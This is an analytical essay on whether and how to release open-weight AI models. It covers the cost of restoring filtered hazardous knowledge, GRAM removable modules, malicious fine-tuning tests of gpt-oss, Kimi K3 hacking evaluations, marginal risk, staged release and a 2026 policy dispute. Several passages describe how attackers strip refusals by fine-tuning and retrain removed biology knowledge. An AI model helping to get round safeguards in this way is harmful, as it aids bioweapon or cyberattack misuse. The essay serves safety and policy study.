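| 1.4 (hardware only) | 2.7 | about $27,000 | 140–550 |
| 4.2 (hardware and algorithms) | 74 | about $740,000 | 3,700–15,000 |

Both rates are very uncertain. The hardware rate is a long-run average, and chip rents can rise when demand is high. The algorithmic rate is even less certain, because progress comes in jumps and estimates depend heavily on the method and period used. If the two rates together cut costs sixfold a year, the barrier would have to cost $2.2 million today.

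The algorithmic rate also describes the cost of training a new model to a given level, whereas the attacker is restoring an old one. The attacker benefits fully from cheaper chips, but gains from better algorithms only as far as they improve fine-tuning. But a safeguard can never be worth more than the cost of building an equivalent model from scratch, which does fall at the faster rate. So $27,000 is a reasonable minimum for a developer to plan with, and $740,000 shows how quickly the protection could disappear.

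Filtering may be more expensive to undo in larger models. If recovery costs kept rising with size as they did in the protein models, undoing the filter on a model with somewhere between 160 billion and 740 billion parameters would cost $27,000 today. But this extrapolates from three model sizes to models at least 50 times larger than any in the study, so it's only a rough guide to how much current safeguards need to improve.

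### Control over the data

All these prices are for an attacker who already has the removed material and knows how to train a model on it. Cheaper chips don't provide either, so the need for both may remain a barrier after computing costs fall. The safeguard therefore also depends partly on whoever controls the hazardous data.

For protein models, the condition gives little protection against known viruses because most of the sequences are already public. Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, is a similar case. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, such as animals and plants, out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how others partly restored the concerning capabilities by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. It concludes that when the data is public and the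 weights are open, such filters slow or deter adversaries but don't block them.

Controls can do more for data that isn't public yet. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, covers a proposal to restrict a small part of all biological data and leave the vast majority open. The smallpox sequence and a method for making its relative horsepox are already online, and no rule can make them private again. But laboratories will produce far more data in the coming years, perhaps including measurements that would teach a model which changes make a virus more dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues consider their results encouraging for such controls, because their models couldn't predict a virus family well without data on that family.

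Developers who filter their training data should be careful with the documents they remove. A specialist classifier has already sorted these from billions of others, so they are a ready-made training set for undoing the filter. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not the filtered-out data. Maiwald and colleagues also withheld their model weights and fine-tuning code.

Fine-tuning a model has historically taken time and expertise, but lack of skill is now a weaker barrier because AI coding agents can do much of the engineering. An untrained group could ask an agent to write and debug the training script and rent the machines. The group would still have trouble judging the biology in the documents it collected and in the retrained model's answers.

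### Knowledge that can be cut out before release

Filtering produces one model for everyone. A developer who wants to publish a safe version and offer vetted virologists a complete one would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest scale. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM, developed by the company AE Studio with Anthropic. GRAM confines each kind of hazardous knowledge to its own set of parameters, called a module, which the developer can delete.

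A language model consists of many layers, and each contains a block of units that does much of the work of storing knowledge. GRAM adds a small module to this block for every hazardous subject. If h is the signal entering the block, the output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. Training then proceeds according to the subject of the text:

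1. On general text, the core does the work and learns from the result. Now and then a random module is switched on too, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.
2. On virology text, the core and the virology module predict the next word together. The module always learns from the result, while the core learns only some of the time.
3. After training, the developer sets the virology module's m to 0 or deletes the module, and much of the virology goes with it.

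One test of this used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The core also learned from half of the specialised batches, which keeps the full model good at these subjects but deliberately leaves some of the knowledge outside the modules. Even so, with a module removed, the model performed about as badly on that subject as one trained on filtered data. Because each of the four modules can be kept or removed, one training run gives 16 combinations.

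GRAM also works better when labels are missing. When the researchers hid the labels on half the data, document filtering let much of the hazardous text through, because it treats anything unlabelled as harmless. The filtered models then predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%, probably because a module that has begun to specialise also learns from much of the unlabelled text on its subject. Real training data will never have perfect labels, so this may be GRAM's most useful property.

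The 60% figure overstates the virology knowledge left in small models, because most of their skill at predicting virology text comes from knowing English and general science. The gap with an ordinary model of the same size widened as the researchers went from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. Roland and colleagues caution in their blog post on the work that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

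For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the modules and publish the rest, while keeping the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned the work in July 2026 as one of the methods that might make open-weight models safer. There is little evidence so far for using it this way. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect an attacker with much more data would partly succeed.

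No one has shown whether training a modular model to follow instructions would strengthen or blur the separation. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Some abilities may overlap too much with ordinary ones to separate. Hacking skill, for example, overlaps heavily with programming skill, so removal probably suits knowledge about pathogens better than knowledge about cyberattacks.

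A developer who needs only two versions may not need GRAM either. It could train one model on filtered data and then fine-tune a small add-on for vetted users, leaving the filtered model unchanged. In Roland and colleagues' main tests, this did about as well as GRAM, but it did worse when they combined several add-ons. They report a fivefold saving in training, but that is for five versions of a model. With either approach, the developer has to guard a small file as well as a large one. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model held about 6% as many parameters as the whole, and a thief who already had the published core would need only the module.

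### What removal is worth in each release mode

Under chat-only access, the provider can keep the knowledge in the model and restrict who uses it, so removal should be compared with safeguards that restrict honest users less. In the earlier example, the group had a 0.002 chance of success through a hosted model. If only one in five successful jailbreaks yielded anything useful after removal, that chance would fall to 0.0004. A classifier that let through 1% of attempts instead of 5% would achieve the same reduction without removing virology knowledge that vetted researchers use.

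Removal is useful for a hosted model because it fails for different reasons than the other safeguards do. A disguised question that gets past both the refusals and the classifier still gets a poor answer from a model that never learned the subject. Removal would also help if someone stole the weights. The filter's main weakness is that a model can still use sensitive information it reads in a prompt or document, but a provider can use this to serve trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a hosted model on filtered data and connecting it to a database of sensitive research when a trusted user is asking.

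Removal suits a fine-tuning API particularly well. Ten examples can be enough to strip a model's refusals, but O'Brien and colleagues needed thousands of specialist documents to teach a model a missing field of biology. That many documents are much harder to hide in an upload, and the provider can look for them with the classifier that filtered the original data. Unlike durable values, removal also protects against plain prompting, because a filtered model lacks the knowledge whether or not the group tunes it.

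Developers can't enforce access-level safeguards on open weights. Among weight-level safeguards, only removing dangerous knowledge has withstood thousands of steps of training by attackers on the missing subject. But, as with refusals, one person can undo it for everyone. For example, a virologist could fine-tune a filtered model on the removed papers for vaccine research and publish it for colleagues, and attackers could then download that version.

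## Deciding whether to release the weights

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its refusals and values, and someone with enough money and data may restore the knowledge it lacks. A developer who wants to publish should plan for both. The public's protection then depends on how much harm the modified model can do, and on the developer's willingness to withhold the weights if that is too much. To measure this, the developer can train the model to be as harmful as possible and compare it with what people can already download. It can also run the model as a hosted service for a while before deciding.

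### Training the model to do its worst

OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch. That budget is more than 30 times that of the small group seeking help with a pathogen. The test has to assume a budget that large because a rich attacker could publish the modified model for everyone else to use.

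The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. To improve its biology skills, they then trained it to use a web browser and to work through specialist material, some public and some from OpenAI's own collections. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

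They compared the result with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and with three open-weight models. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of the "High" capability level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
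| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that experts had used but never put online | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
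| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

Malicious training improved hacking ability much less. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and tested it on harder ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed unless the researchers gave it hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

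Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the model up to the High level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after such training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already did about as well as gpt-oss.

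The test also gave a disappointing result for mild data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology-related data sets by about half before pre-training gpt-oss, but the model did as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove all the relevant documents, and their filtered models did lack the knowledge.

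### What a test at release cannot show

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the danger. Their specialist data was limited, they gave the model only basic tools, and they didn't use further pre-training to restore what the model missed from the filtered documents. Other studies have found that agents are better at hacking when software helps them keep track of their work and delegate parts of it. Someone could build such software for gpt-oss at any time.

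Kimi K3 is an example of how much a model can gain after release. The Chinese company Moonshot launched it in July 2026, and Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available, with 2.7 trillion parameters. Three months later Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which the Kimi blog describes as K3 with substantially more post-training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

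All of that gain came from further training of a model whose weights Moonshot had already committed to publishing. Few attackers could afford to repeat that training, but a test of K3 as it stood in July would have missed most of the capability that further training could add. The skill needed to retrain a model is also falling, as GovAI found for biological models.

A result just below a danger threshold is therefore not good enough. The developer needs a margin to allow for years of better methods, and nobody yet knows how large that margin should be. Repeating the test on their old open models every year would help developers learn how much margin to leave in future releases. They couldn't withdraw a model that had become dangerous, but they could warn people.

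### Whether later releases had the same test

Malicious fine-tuning has not become standard practice. Before releasing Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Meta compared it with three other open models but left out malicious fine-tuning. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta assumed a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason, since novices can use a copy that an expert has stripped of its safeguards. Meta acknowledged that a fuller evaluation of hacking skills would include malicious fine-tuning, because models sometimes described a solution in general terms instead of solving the challenge, possibly as a result of their safety training.

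The omission probably didn't change Meta's decision. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges in one set, compared with 7 to 11 for the other models, and a model of its size isn't near the frontier. The same omission could be serious for a stronger model.

Moonshot's test of K3.1 Pro is closer to what is needed. The company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and compared the resulting model with a version trained with that material included. The released model solved 81% of the exploitation tasks, and the other version solved 90.5%. This comparison measures the effect of removing the material, but not what the model could do after an attacker had trained it on what was removed, and hacking material is easy to find.

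Developers can also bring in outside testers, who have less reason to stop at a convenient result. To run a worst-case test, though, these testers would need permission to train the model. The cybersecurity firms Gray Swan and Irregular tested Beam before deployment, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Marginal risk

A new model adds little danger if people can already download one that is just as capable. Marginal risk is the extra risk from a release compared with a world in which the developer keeps the weights. If P₁ is the chance that the group succeeds once the model is out, and P₀ is its chance with everything else it can already get, the marginal risk is

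P₁ − P₀

Developers can use this idea to decide how much testing a release needs. Tse and colleagues recommend standardised evaluations for an open release that equals the best closed models, and the most intensive testing, with outside audits and continuous monitoring, for one that exceeds them. They note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

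Comparing a model with rival open models can mislead if only one side has been fine-tuned for harm. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss this way but left the rival models as they were, so they probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, which is the safer error. A developer who compared its own model, refusals intact, with rival models whose refusals had been removed would understate the added risk. Hosted models are also a poor baseline, because their providers can monitor and ban a group that misuses them, or withdraw the model.

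Test scores also don't measure price. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute compared two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, a task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A release can make an attack about 45 times cheaper without making any new attack possible. The saving matters much more to someone attacking thousands of companies than to a group that needs one good answer.

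K3.1 Pro is an example of a developer acting on marginal risk. Constantin reports that Moonshot cut the hacking material so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. The uncut version would have set a new record for open models on Moonshot's test, where DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, but the released version did not. The cut worked as a limit on marginal risk, but the model Moonshot was about to publish was still more than twice as good at exploiting software as the one it had launched in July.

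### Small steps add up

If every developer compares its model with the latest open release, the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose developers release a model's weights only if the model raises the group's chance of success to at most 1.1 times what it is with the best open model. With four such releases a year, the chance could grow to 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times its starting value in three years, even though every release followed the rule.

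The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this objection, and so do Wallace and colleagues, who warn that a series of releases could carry open models to high or critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". They suggest considering absolute risk as well. A developer can set a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level, and refuse to publish any model that exceeds it under malicious fine-tuning, whatever rivals have done.

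| | No open model is as capable | Open models are already as capable |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case version below the fixed limit | Publish after a hosted stage | Publish |
| Worst-case version above the fixed limit | Keep the weights | Disputed |

If a rival has already released the weights of a model above the limit, a developer whose own model is above it should still keep its weights private, unless its model offers honest users something important that the rival's lacks. This case is disputed, and it will become common as open models improve. The argument for publishing is that withholding the weights stops nobody, since attackers can use the rival model. But if that model already gives attackers everything they want, it also gives honest users much of what they want, so the benefit of another release is small too. The new model may also be cheaper, easier to fine-tune or better at some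 dangerous task that nobody tested. And if the rival's release was a mistake, a second release above the limit makes it harder for anyone to treat the first as one.

Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much marginal risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can publish weights it has held back but can't take back weights it has published. This makes waiting valuable if the developer might learn something in the meantime. Let b be the benefit to honest users of each month of earlier release, m the number of months the developer waits, q the chance that the wait reveals a reason not to publish, and L the extra harm that publishing would then have caused. Waiting is worth it when

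q × L > b × m

For example, if each month of delay costs $10 million (all numbers here are invented), waiting three months costs $30 million. If waiting has a one-in-1,000 chance of avoiding $100 billion of harm (L), it is worth $100 million, so the developer should wait. If an equally capable open model is already out and L is only $10 billion, the same chance is worth $10 million, so the developer should publish. The result depends heavily on L, which nobody can estimate well.

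Today's stages are much shorter than the nine months over which OpenAI released GPT-2. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the hosted model's hacking skills. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July:

| Test | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
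|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing exploits in browser software | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that gave full control of the target | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the full simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once given initial access. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting the attack. K3 was better at hacking than earlier open models but well behind closed ones.

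Moonshot then released the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported. Outsiders had been given 11 days with the hosted model, and the government test appeared four days before the planned release date. In the formula, q is close to zero if the developer has announced a date and would publish anyway. The hosted stage works as a safeguard only if the developer says beforehand which results would make it withhold the weights and gives testers enough time to find them.

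K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern, launching as a hosted model on 23 October with the weights promised by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were released. Outsiders can query a hosted model, but they can't retrain it unless the developer lets them. Giving a few trusted testers the weights early would solve this, but the weights might leak.

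### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models is the time people have to prepare. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be smaller. It also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

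The gap between open and closed models varies a lot between skills. K3 came close to leading closed models on popular tests but lagged far behind in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder. On one test of coding agents in October, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. So a developer can't assume its model is several months behind the frontier in the skill that worries it, and has to measure that skill directly.

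### The dispute of July 2026

K3's launch started a political argument in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation.

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control of the weights after release. They oppose a ban because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models, and because many researchers can examine an open model and repair its weaknesses. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a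 few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. OpenAI and Google signed late, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including EleutherAI, which helped develop the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the people who might misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not its weights are open. To prevent misuse, he wants mandatory safety tests before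 release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities.

Axios reports that critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business of selling closed models. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition but denied that this was ever the goal. The signatories have business interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to head off US limits on open models, and thought the concern was reasonable after the government's order against Claude Fable 5. Since both sides stand to gain, their motives don't help much in deciding who is right.

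Scott Alexander took a third position in August in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable in the long run but argues against spending political effort on a ban now. People hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one, he argues, so early action is worth the political effort only where the first small disaster would come too late, as with a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win. He expects criminals using open models to cause damage gradually, and governments to act long before it becomes catastrophic. For example, he argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it 1,000 times as effective, and that the first few deaths will bring a ban. Waiting also gives supporters of open models a chance to be proved right, which Alexander thinks they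 deserve because open weights are the only way for people to truly own their AI.

### Where the positions conflict

The signatories think open access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as the example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it takes years even in the best case, as with the Covid vaccines. The signatories have a stronger argument in hacking, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it in days. Closed models' lead of 4 to 7 months gives defenders with access to them time to do this, but would help little in developing a vaccine. A developer should therefore set a stricter limit for biology than for hacking. The letter's argument doesn't count against this because it is mostly about cybersecurity.

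The signatories are right that open models help safety research. Most of the experiments on durable safeguards and knowledge removal needed access to the weights, and AISI says some of its own work did too. But researchers can do much of this work on models well below any dangerous level of capability, so its value isn't a reason to publish the most capable ones.

Alexander's argument depends on a warning arriving in time. Alexander names the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may try anything between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. If serious attempts happen at an average rate of λ a year and that interval lasts T years, the chance of no attempt at all is

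e^(−λT)

With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, the chance of no warning is about 61%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. At two attempts a year, the chance falls to about 14%. Both rates are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how often attacks are attempted, which nobody has measured. Alexander also expects hacking to alarm people sooner.

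A ban after the first disaster would also stop only later releases. Copies of existing models would remain on people's disks, and the jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro suggests that further training could make some of them much more dangerous. Alexander's plan works if the model behind the small disaster could never cause a large one, even after years of better tools. That is a reasonable assumption for hacking today, but a poor one for biology once an open model reaches OpenAI's High level.

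Amodei says that testing under his proposal would have to be global, including China, and thinks this may be possible because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in China's interest too. British and American institutes were able to test K3 within a week of its launch, so testing a foreign model is feasible, but their results gave neither government a say over whether Moonshot published. Moonshot's decision to trim K3.1 Pro shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes hold back voluntarily, although Moonshot set the limit itself.

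Amodei's post also leaves open what should happen to a model that fails the tests. Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers can't publish a model that fails, mandatory testing could rule out the most capable open models without a ban. This may be why some supporters of open weights don't trust the distinction between mandatory testing and a ban.

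### Defences outside the model

Some safeguards work whichever model is used. The group seeking help with a pathogen still has to obtain it, and one way is to buy pieces of its DNA from a company that makes DNA to order. Such companies can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model gives the group a 0.5 chance of producing a weapon. Screening that stops nine orders in ten would cut that chance to 0.05. Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, since the group needs to find just one that doesn't.

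For hacking, the equivalent is ordinary security work, such as installing updates quickly and limiting what an intruder can reach. AISI repeats advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations invest in these basics and use AI for defence. An intruder with K3 did best against a simulated company with no active defenders. Wallace and colleagues also call for broader investment in resilience, because they expect even small open models may one day reach the High level.
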